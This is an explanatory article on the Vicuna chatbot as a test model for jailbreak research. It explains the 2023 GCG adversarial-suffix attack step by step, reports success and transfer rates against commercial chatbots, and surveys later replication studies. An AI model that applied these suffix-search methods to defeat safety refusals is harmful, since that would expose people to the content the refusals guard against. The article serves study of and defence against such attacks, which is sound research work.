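# Vicuna as a test model for jailbreak and adversarial-attack research

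## What was Vicuna, and why did attack researchers use it?

Vicuna is a family of chatbots released between March and August 2023 by LMSYS, an academic group with members at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. It has open weights, which means anyone can download the billions of numbers that training produced, run the model on their own machine and inspect its internal workings. LMSYS built it as a cheap, open counterpart to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

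Researchers who study how to break chatbots' safety training soon adopted Vicuna as a standard test model. In the best-known result, published in July 2023 as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues used Vicuna to compute strings of text that made it comply with harmful requests. The same strings also worked, to very different degrees, on commercial chatbots whose weights were not public.

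### How LMSYS built it

LMSYS announced the first Vicuna model, with 13 billion parameters, on 30 March 2023. LMSYS built it from LLaMA, a language model from Meta that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn LLaMA into a chatbot, LMSYS trained it further on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. In its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put the cost at around $300 for the 13-billion-parameter model and $140 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training took a day on eight A100 graphics processors, and LMSYS saved money by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment.

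LMSYS trained Vicuna with supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that, given the conversation so far, the model assigns a higher probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer. LMSYS computed the error only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to write ChatGPT's replies and not the users' messages. This makes Vicuna an imitation model, which is a model that learns from another model's outputs to answer in a similar way.

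LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk pointing to the words "fun and non-scientific evaluation". The team had put 80 questions to several chatbots and asked GPT-4 to score each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Berkeley, questioned the value of such scores. The group trained its own ChatGPT imitations on similar data and found that they picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On a test of factual questions, though, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

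Four versions of Vicuna came out within about four months. The dates and base models below come from the list LMSYS keeps with its code.

| Version | Released | Base model | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 30 March 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13 | LLaMA licence, non-commercial |
| v1.1 | 12 April 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13 | LLaMA licence, non-commercial |
| v1.3 | 22 June 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33 | LLaMA licence, non-commercial |
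| v1.5 | 1 August 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13 | Llama 2 Community License |

Because of Meta's licence, LMSYS published only "delta weights" for v0 and v1.1, the difference between each of Vicuna's numbers and the corresponding number in LLaMA. Users had to get LLaMA separately and run a script to add the two together. From v1.3 on, LMSYS supplied complete weights, still under LLaMA's terms, according to project documentation cited in the European Open Source AI Index (2025). The program code was always under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. LMSYS also made the online demo subject to OpenAI's terms for data from its services and to ShareGPT's privacy practices.

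LMSYS also doubled the amount of ShareGPT training text for v1.3, and the team's follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), gives the count as 125,000 conversations after cleaning. So "Vicuna-7B" in a research paper can refer to any of four models, each built on one of two base models. The attack paper of July 2023 came out before v1.5, so its Vicuna models must be based on the first LLaMA.

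### Where the refusals came from

A refusal is a chatbot's answer declining a request, typically with an apology and a short reason. Developers train models to refuse because a model trained on much of the web can reproduce its dangerous and abusive parts. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Early jailbreaks were social tricks that people wrote by hand, such as falsely claiming to study AI safety.

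Commercial developers usually teach refusal with preference optimization, which is training on comparisons between better and worse answers. In the most familiar form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This gives the chatbot a signal about what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning only supplies examples to copy.

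Vicuna was not trained with preference optimization. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* for v1.5 lists only supervised fine-tuning, and the example training command in its documentation starts from plain Llama 2, not from the chat version that Meta had trained for safety. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) sort 13 open models by training method and put Vicuna outside the group trained with preference optimization. LMSYS warned in its announcement that Vicuna "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety", and in a later paper counted it among open models "without safety-related training".

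Yet Vicuna refuses some requests. LMSYS does not explain why in its announcement, model card or training notes, but Vicuna probably learned to refuse from the ShareGPT conversations it trained on, in which ChatGPT sometimes refused users. The best evidence comes from Gudibande and colleagues, who gave their imitation models sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The more ChatGPT conversations a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. Those models shared Vicuna's base, and more than half of their data came from ShareGPT, so the finding very probably applies to Vicuna too. This remains an inference, since outsiders cannot count the refusals in a dataset LMSYS never released. LMSYS also filtered out some "inappropriate" samples, and it is not known how this affected the number of refusals.

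This history makes some descriptions of Vicuna in the attack literature a little misleading. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as a version of LLaMA "aligned via fine-tuning to prevent toxic generations". That fairly describes the effect of the fine-tuning, but LMSYS did not claim it as a goal.

### White-box and black-box access

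Someone who attacks ChatGPT from outside has black-box access, meaning they can send text and read the reply but can't see the weights or architecture. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself. Open weights give everyone white-box access, which helps automated attacks mainly by letting them compute gradients.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to open its reply with a particular phrase. They can measure how far off they are with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that phrase:

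loss = −log p(phrase | input)

The loss is large when the phrase is unlikely and approaches zero as the phrase becomes certain. The gradient is a list of numbers describing how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A search program can use it to find promising edits. Without it, the program would have to test replacements one by one across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

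Computing a gradient means working backwards through the network, using the weights at every step. If a layer turns its input x into y = Wx, where W is a table of weights, then the gradient with respect to x is the transpose of W multiplied by the gradient with respect to y. An attacker without W cannot do this calculation, and a black-box attacker who sees only finished text also lacks the probabilities needed to compute the loss.

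An attacker can get around this by computing the attack on an open model, called the source, and then trying it on a closed one, called the target. If the attack also works on the target, it is said to transfer. The attacker needs an open model that resembles the closed one closely enough, including in its refusals.

### What made Vicuna convenient

Zou and colleagues say they chose their source models "largely for simplicity", and other combinations would have been possible.

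To begin with, it refused often enough to be worth attacking. If a model complies with everything, an attack on it measures nothing. Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B, with no attack at all, gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests they took from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had built. For Koala, a comparable Berkeley chatbot, the figure was 32%. (Vicuna did worse on some other collections, up to 35% on one of them.)

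Vicuna had also largely withstood earlier automated attacks. In June 2023, a month before the suffix paper, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing white-box methods that changed up to 30 tokens of a user's message to make a model produce toxic words. When the altered tokens came after the question, the better method succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% of the time on Vicuna. The researchers did not conclude that Vicuna was safe, because the same methods failed even in test cases where they knew that a successful input existed. Weak attacks therefore explained at least part of the failure. Finding a stronger attack remained an open problem, and Vicuna was freely available to researchers who wanted to work on it.

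Vicuna's modest hardware requirements were another consideration. According to the documentation of LMSYS's *FastChat*, the group's software for training, running and evaluating chatbots, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory for chatting, and the 13-billion one about 28. Storing the model's weights at lower precision roughly halves this, so the larger model fits on a single 16-gigabyte card. Computing gradients takes more memory, because the program has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, but a university laboratory can still do it.

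Another reason to use Vicuna was its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The attack's gradient contains one value for every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B share a vocabulary, so Zou and colleagues could add the two models' gradients together and search for one string that worked on both. Gradients from models with different tokenizers can't be added this way, so Meade and colleagues later could not combine Google's Gemma or the Starling models with Llama 2 in a joint attack.

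Vicuna was also convenient because its chat template was public. Chat software wraps each user message in a template, which adds an opening instruction, a label for the user's turn and another label that marks where the answer should begin. An attacker controls only the user's part, and the fixed text that follows it makes the attack harder, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A realistic test therefore has to reproduce the template exactly. LMSYS documented Vicuna's template and published it with FastChat, including a change in v1.1 that replaced the row of hash signs between turns with the model's own end-of-text token. The opening instruction describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, but it doesn't tell the model to decline anything, so any refusals under this template had to come from the model's weights.

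### What the public demo recorded

LMSYS also ran Vicuna as a free website, and the logs became research data on jailbreaks that ordinary users tried. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, sampled 10,166 opening messages from the demo's first two weeks. They judged 7.10% of the messages toxic and labelled 1.75% as jailbreak attempts, meaning that they hid a request for toxic output in harmless-looking text. OpenAI's moderation service, which LMSYS was using to screen the demo, flagged only 10.5% of these attempts as toxic, and Google's Perspective tool flagged 1.2%. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. Almost half were with Vicuna-13B, which got most of its traffic from being the site's default. They counted 15,925 "attempts" and 13,463 "successes" against Vicuna-13B, compared with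 831 and 53 against Llama-2-13B-chat. These labels are loose, because an attempt is any conversation in which the moderation service flagged a user's message, whether or not the user tried a trick, and a success is any in which it flagged a model's reply. Different people also brought different requests to each model. For a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested six models on the same 50 jailbreak conversations. The moderation service flagged 66% of the replies from Vicuna-13B v1.5, 34% from GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4, and 16% from Llama-2-13B-chat.

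## How did the 2023 suffix attack work, and how often did it succeed?

Automatic attacks on chatbots were weak before GCG, the search method that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. Carlini and colleagues measured this weakness on GPT-2, a small older model. They used brute force to find inputs that made the model produce one particular, very unlikely token, then gave the same cases to the two methods that had largely failed on Vicuna. The better method found a working input in 11% of cases and the other in 3%. With ten times as many tokens to alter, the figures rose only to 31% and just under 10%.

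Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would break text-only chatbots, partly because image attacks already broke chatbots that accept pictures. Their altered images succeeded every time on every image-accepting chatbot they tested, including two built on Vicuna. Images are easier to attack than text because a program can follow the gradient by changing each pixel slightly, whereas in text it has to replace whole tokens.

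One way around this is to search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent tokens. The search is easy because embeddings can vary continuously. But nobody can type the result into a chat window, because it almost never matches a real token, as Kolter (2023), one of the suffix attack's inventors, pointed out in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

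Zou and colleagues overcame the problem with a method they called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses gradients only to suggest token swaps, then tests the swaps on the model. They say each component already existed in a similar form, and that the gain came from combining them carefully.

### The target and the loss

GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix of meaningless-looking text. It searches for a suffix that makes the model start its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The search targets only this opening. Zou and colleagues relied on models' tendency to continue a harmful reply once they have started it, which Carlini and colleagues had already found.

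The target restates the request after "Sure" to keep the reply on topic. If the target were "Sure" alone, the search might find a suffix that makes the model agree but then ignore the request and tell a joke. A complete harmful answer would be too specific a target, because it is only one of many the model might give and would tie the suffix to a single request.

The search tries to lower the loss on this opening. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability inside the loss is a product. For an opening made of tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃:

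loss = −log [ p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | input, t₁) × p(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) ]

If a user asks for a poem and the model gives the three tokens of the target opening probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.04. The model would therefore open its reply this way 4% of the time, and the loss is −ln 0.04 = 3.22. If swapping one token of the suffix raises the probabilities to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the product rises to 0.288 and the loss falls to 1.24. GCG would then continue its search from the new suffix.

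### How the search chooses a swap

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. In the main comparisons, the suffix was 20 tokens long. Models of the LLaMA family have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to the team's later explainer, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. That makes about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step, too many to test.

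GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of token swaps. Mathematically, each token enters the model as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a one in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list roughly estimates how the loss would change for every possible replacement. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes and a swap replaces the whole token, so GCG does not simply take the swap with the best estimate.

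Each step in the experiments went as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for all 20 positions at once.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and repeat.

Most of GCG comes from a method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues introduced in *AutoPrompt* (2020). They wanted to find out what language models had learned, for instance by searching for words that would get a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Like GCG, AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and tests them exactly. But it chooses one position in the text before each round and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its tests over all positions. If AutoPrompt's chosen position has no useful replacement,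 the round produces no improvement. Zou and colleagues called the change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by how much it helped.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix found this way might work only on the request it was computed for. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 different requests and chose the swap that lowered the total. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before combining the gradients. They began the search with a single request and added another whenever the current suffix worked on all the requests included so far, which gave better results than starting with all 25.

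They also added up the losses from Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B so that the suffix would not depend on the quirks of one model. They noticed that searches over several requests and models tended to produce suffixes with some structure, including scraps of English that roughly matched the objective.

### What it cost

Testing 512 suffixes per step for 500 steps takes 256,000 model evaluations for one request on one model. With 25 requests and two models, the total could approach 12.8 million, although adding the requests gradually keeps it lower.

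In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed GCG on a single A100 graphics processor. A step took 4.8 seconds on Vicuna-7B and 9.2 seconds on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, so 500 steps take 40 minutes on Vicuna and about 77 on Llama 2. Nearly all of the time goes into testing. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each step on a newer H100 processor took about 0.1 seconds for the gradient and about 1.2 for the tests.

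This is why a small open model mattered. The computation needed for each evaluation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times the size of Vicuna-7B would need about ten times as much. Even with a gradient to shortlist the swaps, an attacker who tested them through a commercial chatbot would have to send hundreds of thousands of messages.

### Results on the models under direct attack

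Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. This is a demanding test of control over the output, since the strings average 16 tokens. An attack on an instruction succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The attack success rate is the share of strings or instructions for which the attack succeeds.

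The team wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions as examples, then had an "uncensored" offshoot of Vicuna generate the collection by imitating five examples at a time. The results are repetitive. *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, reports that AdvBench contains only 58 distinct harmful behaviours, and a practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) made a similar complaint.

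The table gives success rates in percent for GCG and three older methods. GBDA is the weaker of the two methods that Carlini and colleagues had tested, and PEZ is another method that works through embeddings. Each rate is based on 100 test items.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix on held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
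| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 84 |

The last column covers requests that were not used in the search. A single GCG suffix got Vicuna to comply with 98 of 100 of them, but AutoPrompt did equally well. Vicuna was so easy to break that both methods succeeded on nearly all the harmful requests, and GCG's advantage on this model appears only in the much harder task of producing exact strings. On Llama 2, GCG did much better than AutoPrompt, with a success rate of 84% against 35%.

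There are two reasons for caution about the held-out figures. AdvBench is so repetitive that many of the "new" requests probably closely resembled the 25 used in the search. Each figure also comes from a single suffix, so luck in the search may have played a part. Luck might explain why, on Llama 2, one shared suffix did better (84%) than suffixes tailored to individual requests (56%). One would expect the tailored suffixes to do at least as well, and Zou and colleagues don't explain why they didn't.

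### Results on other companies' chatbots

The team had not planned to attack commercial products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they were discussing their results on an open model when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and it worked.

For the systematic test, Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, producing two suffixes. They computed a third on both Vicuna models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another chatbot based on LLaMA. According to *QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced Guanaco, its developers trained it on OASST1, a collection of conversations whose rules forbade contributors from using GPT models. Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests from AdvBench. The success rates are again in percent.

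| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna alone | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
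| Success if any suffix worked | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

Suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone jailbroke GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 on about a third of the requests, but they almost never worked against Anthropic's models. These figures are slightly inflated, because Zou and colleagues report whichever of the two Vicuna suffixes did better on each target.

For the headline figures in the bottom row, the researchers tried up to four suffixes on each request (the three short ones and the long one made by joining them) and counted a success if any of them worked. These figures are a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but they are not the success rate of a single universal suffix. They also depend on Guanaco.

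The suffix computed with Guanaco added raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but it did worse on GPT-4 than the better Vicuna suffix. Again this was a single run, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from Guanaco rather than chance. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped explain their success against OpenAI's models, but the Claude 1 result came from adding models without that training.

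Searching longer did not always help. In the run with four source models, success on the black-box targets rose during the first half and then started to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialized to the source models.

PaLM-2's success rates were measured more leniently than those of the GPT and Claude models. Zou and colleagues set those models to give the same answer every time, but let PaLM-2 answer with some randomness, collected eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied. Even if each reply had only an independent 5% chance of complying, about 34% of requests would count as successes, slightly more than the 31.7% in the table. In the bottom row, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances per request.

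The paper's best-known illustrations can also mislead. One shows Google's Bard, a public chatbot, giving a harmful answer, but the measured success rates are for PaLM-2. The model called "Claude 1" was Claude Instant, a lighter model. For the Claude 2 illustration, a person first had to engage the chatbot in a word game that disguised key terms in the request. The automatic attack alone succeeded on only about eight of the 388 requests to Claude 2. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and got nearly all of them to work, but the table doesn't include those successes.

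The same suffixes also worked on several open models, in some cases almost every time. Not all of these successes are strong evidence that the suffixes were effective. Pythia-12B complied with nearly every request when the researchers only told it to start its reply with "Sure, here's", so it had few refusals for the suffix to overcome.

Accounts of the paper give slightly different totals because the paper itself is inconsistent. Its table gives success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but its text gives 87.9% and 53.6% in one place and "up to 84%" for both in another. For exact strings on Llama 2, the table gives 57% and one passage of the text gives 55%. The differences are small except for GPT-4, where the table puts the success rate below half and the text puts it above. The table is the better source because it breaks the results down by method.

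### Disclosure and publication

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same week the paper came out, on Thursday, 27 July 2023. A few days might be enough to block particular strings, but hardly enough to retrain a model. The three companies said they were working to make their models more robust.

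OpenAI and Google adjusted their products after the disclosure, according to Government Technology, but the fixes were incomplete. In December 2023, Kolter demonstrated the attack live on ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, with a suffix closely resembling one in the paper. Kolter warned the audience that it worked only about half the time, but it worked on the first try. By then Claude 1 had become much harder to attack, apparently because Anthropic had carried over a defence from Claude 2, though Kolter said some manual effort could still break it.

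The team published its method, code and test collection, but held back some of the suffixes. On their website, Zou and colleagues argued that the technique was simple, had appeared in similar forms before and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they expected a new automatic one to add little harm for the time being. They also doubted that companies could ever fully patch the weakness, since a decade of work on similar attacks against image classifiers had not solved the problem there. Co-author Matt Fredrikson said in Carnegie Mellon's account that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence.

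The researchers acknowledged that the argument about harm depended on what chatbots could do in 2023. They expected the risks to grow as people built language models into systems that act on their own, and gave that as a reason for making the weakness public early.

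## Did Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers make the attack transfer?

Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers may have helped the 2023 suffixes work on GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. It can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on chatbots that Vicuna did not imitate. Later experiments on imitation and transfer have produced conflicting results.

### The hypothesis

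Zou and colleagues suggested the idea while discussing why newer models seemed harder to attack. The suffixes worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2. They warned that this apparent progress in safety might be misleading, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and was therefore "in some sense a distilled version" of GPT-3.5.

Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between models trained independently. A plausible reason is that a model trained on another's outputs picks up some of its mistakes, so an input that exploits a shared mistake works on both. If chatbots behave the same way, Claude's low attack success rates may only reflect the researchers' choice to compute their suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they aren't evidence that Claude was safer.

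Zou and colleagues also proposed testing this by making similar imitations of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, computing suffixes on them, and checking whether the success rates on the original models went up.

### Evidence in the 2023 results

The results for suffixes computed on Vicuna alone are the most useful for judging the hypothesis. These suffixes worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 alike, whereas GPT-3.5 should stand out if imitation mattered a great deal. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with more requests than GPT-3.5 did, so the suffixes added 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4. That difference fits the hypothesis, but with only two Vicuna suffixes it could easily be luck.

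Both comparisons are confounded. OpenAI built both GPT models and probably trained them in similar ways, so an imitation of one may resemble the other. PaLM-2 came from a different company, but the attack had eight tries per request against it, which inflates the success rate. Claude 1 fits the hypothesis better, because suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone almost never broke it. But suffixes optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco broke it more often, even though Guanaco was not an imitation of Claude.

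One chart in the paper comes close to the proposed test. It compares suffixes computed on different source models by their average success against a group of black-box models. According to the caption, the best result came from "LLaMA models finetuned on Claude outputs". Zou and colleagues don't name these models. The only source models they name for the transfer tests are Vicuna and Guanaco, so the caption may refer to an experiment they don't describe, or it may misdescribe Guanaco. The average also doesn't show whether the gain came mainly from Claude, which would support the hypothesis, or from the GPT models and PaLM-2, which would count against it.

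Zou and colleagues also suggested that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses, whether or not one imitates the other. The attack worked to some extent on Bard and Claude, even though both probably differed a lot from Vicuna in design and training.

### The replication on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with more runs and more targets. They used three groups of source models from the 2023 paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna with both sizes of Guanaco. For each group they computed three suffixes and tested them on 13 open models. They reported the gain from each suffix, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and counted negative gains as zero.

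The mean gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, even though the researchers tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier. Some suffixes did transfer to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but not to OpenChat-3.5-7B.

The three models with no gain had all gone through preference optimization. GPT-3.5 had too, but Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 result on it, while they saw little transfer to GPT-4. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than anything in the original paper, because the exception is the model that Vicuna was trained to imitate, but it is only one exception. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their GPT results, because OpenAI could have patched the models against such suffixes or placed filters around them. They also computed their suffixes on Vicuna v1.5, which is built on Llama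 2 and is not quite the same model as the one used in 2023.

Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between closely related models. Those computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and those computed on the 13B model failed on the 7B model. This was partly because the suffixes were weak even on the model they were computed on. When tested on Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes computed on that same model gave a mean gain of only four points.

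### Copying refusals without the resistance

Meade and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, but they wanted to know whether a model could become resistant to suffixes by imitating a resistant model. They trained the base Llama 2 model, before any chat training, on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The imitator learned to refuse but was still easy to attack. With no attack, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five collections, compared with none for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 12% for Vicuna-7B. The suffix search broke the imitator within the first few steps, but made slow and often poor progress on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

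The imitator was also one of 21 source groups whose suffixes Meade and colleagues tried on other models. Even the best of those groups produced almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. So suffixes computed on the imitator hardly worked on the original, even though both started from the same base model. Meade and colleagues don't discuss this as a test of the imitation hypothesis, but it directly contradicts any claim that imitation is enough for suffixes to transfer. Llama 2 may be unusually hard to attack, given how few suffixes worked on it at all.

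All this fits the finding by Gudibande and colleagues that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style but not its knowledge. If imitation changes only a model's style, it is hard to see why the imitator should share the original's deeper weaknesses.

### Vicuna and Llama 2 compared as sources

Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat are a convenient pair for testing the hypothesis. Both start from Llama 2, but LMSYS trained Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT, while Meta did its own training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If imitating ChatGPT helps the attack transfer, suffixes optimized on Vicuna should work better on GPT-3.5 than those optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

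In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) tested suffixes found with their own search method. On 200 requests to GPT-3.5, suffixes from Vicuna-7B succeeded 40 times (20%) and suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat 42 times (21%), with no sign that training on ChatGPT's answers gave Vicuna an advantage. GPT-3.5 may have answered some of those requests even without a suffix, which would make a real difference harder to see. Biswas and colleagues had only "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude.

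However, a result in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that training on ChatGPT's answers did help. The result comes from a comparison of GCG with PAIR, a method in which one language model writes readable jailbreak prompts and revises them after seeing the target's replies. Prompts that PAIR had found on Vicuna transferred better than GCG's suffixes from Vicuna to every target except GPT-3.5, so GCG did comparatively well on the one model that Vicuna imitates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* doesn't discuss imitation in its explanation, which is that PAIR's readable prompts may exploit weaknesses that many models share because their training data are similar.

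### A test with other models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the closest test so far of the general idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first studied which jailbreaks transfer between existing models, then tested whether imitation makes transfer more likely.

For the first question, they tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten replies, and its success on the target model by the highest score among the target's ten replies.

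They also needed a measure of how alike two models are. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless requests and recorded how each model represented them internally. For every request they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours, and compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on at least one list

The measure ranges from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. Because the requests are harmless, it should not depend on how the models refuse.

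Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. No pair with high similarity showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems helpful but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

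Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate a model from another family, using only that model's answers to harmless requests. When a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that their lists shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks transferred more often from the imitator to the model it imitated than they had before the training, both for the fixed collection of inputs and for suffixes computed on the imitators.

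Imitation changes more than a model's style, at least in these models, and it can make attacks transfer better. That supports the mechanism Zou and colleagues suggested. It doesn't show how much the mechanism contributed in 2023, since Angell and colleagues used neither Vicuna nor any closed model as a target. They also compared each model only with itself before the training, so a fuller test would check whether imitating a third, unrelated model produces a smaller gain.

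These findings may be compatible with the failed transfer from the Llama 2 imitator. Meade and colleagues tested only GCG suffixes and took one reply to each request, while Angell and colleagues used many kinds of jailbreak and counted the worst of ten replies. An increase in partial or occasional successes would show up in Angell and colleagues' experiment but might not in Meade and colleagues'.

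Similarity between models also cannot fully explain transfer, because suffixes can transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, including Vicuna-13B. Suffixes from a small Llama 3.2 model, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on a Qwen model than the Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. The best predictors of success were how strongly the request alone triggered the model's internal refusal signal and how far the suffix pushed the model away from that signal. Similarity in meaning between requests had little effect, and almost none for Vicuna.

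This suggests that, because Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, a search on it can stop at a suffix too weak for a better-protected model. Ball and colleagues didn't test this.

### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Suffixes from small open models now seem to have little effect on leading closed ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and tested the resulting suffixes on seven other models.

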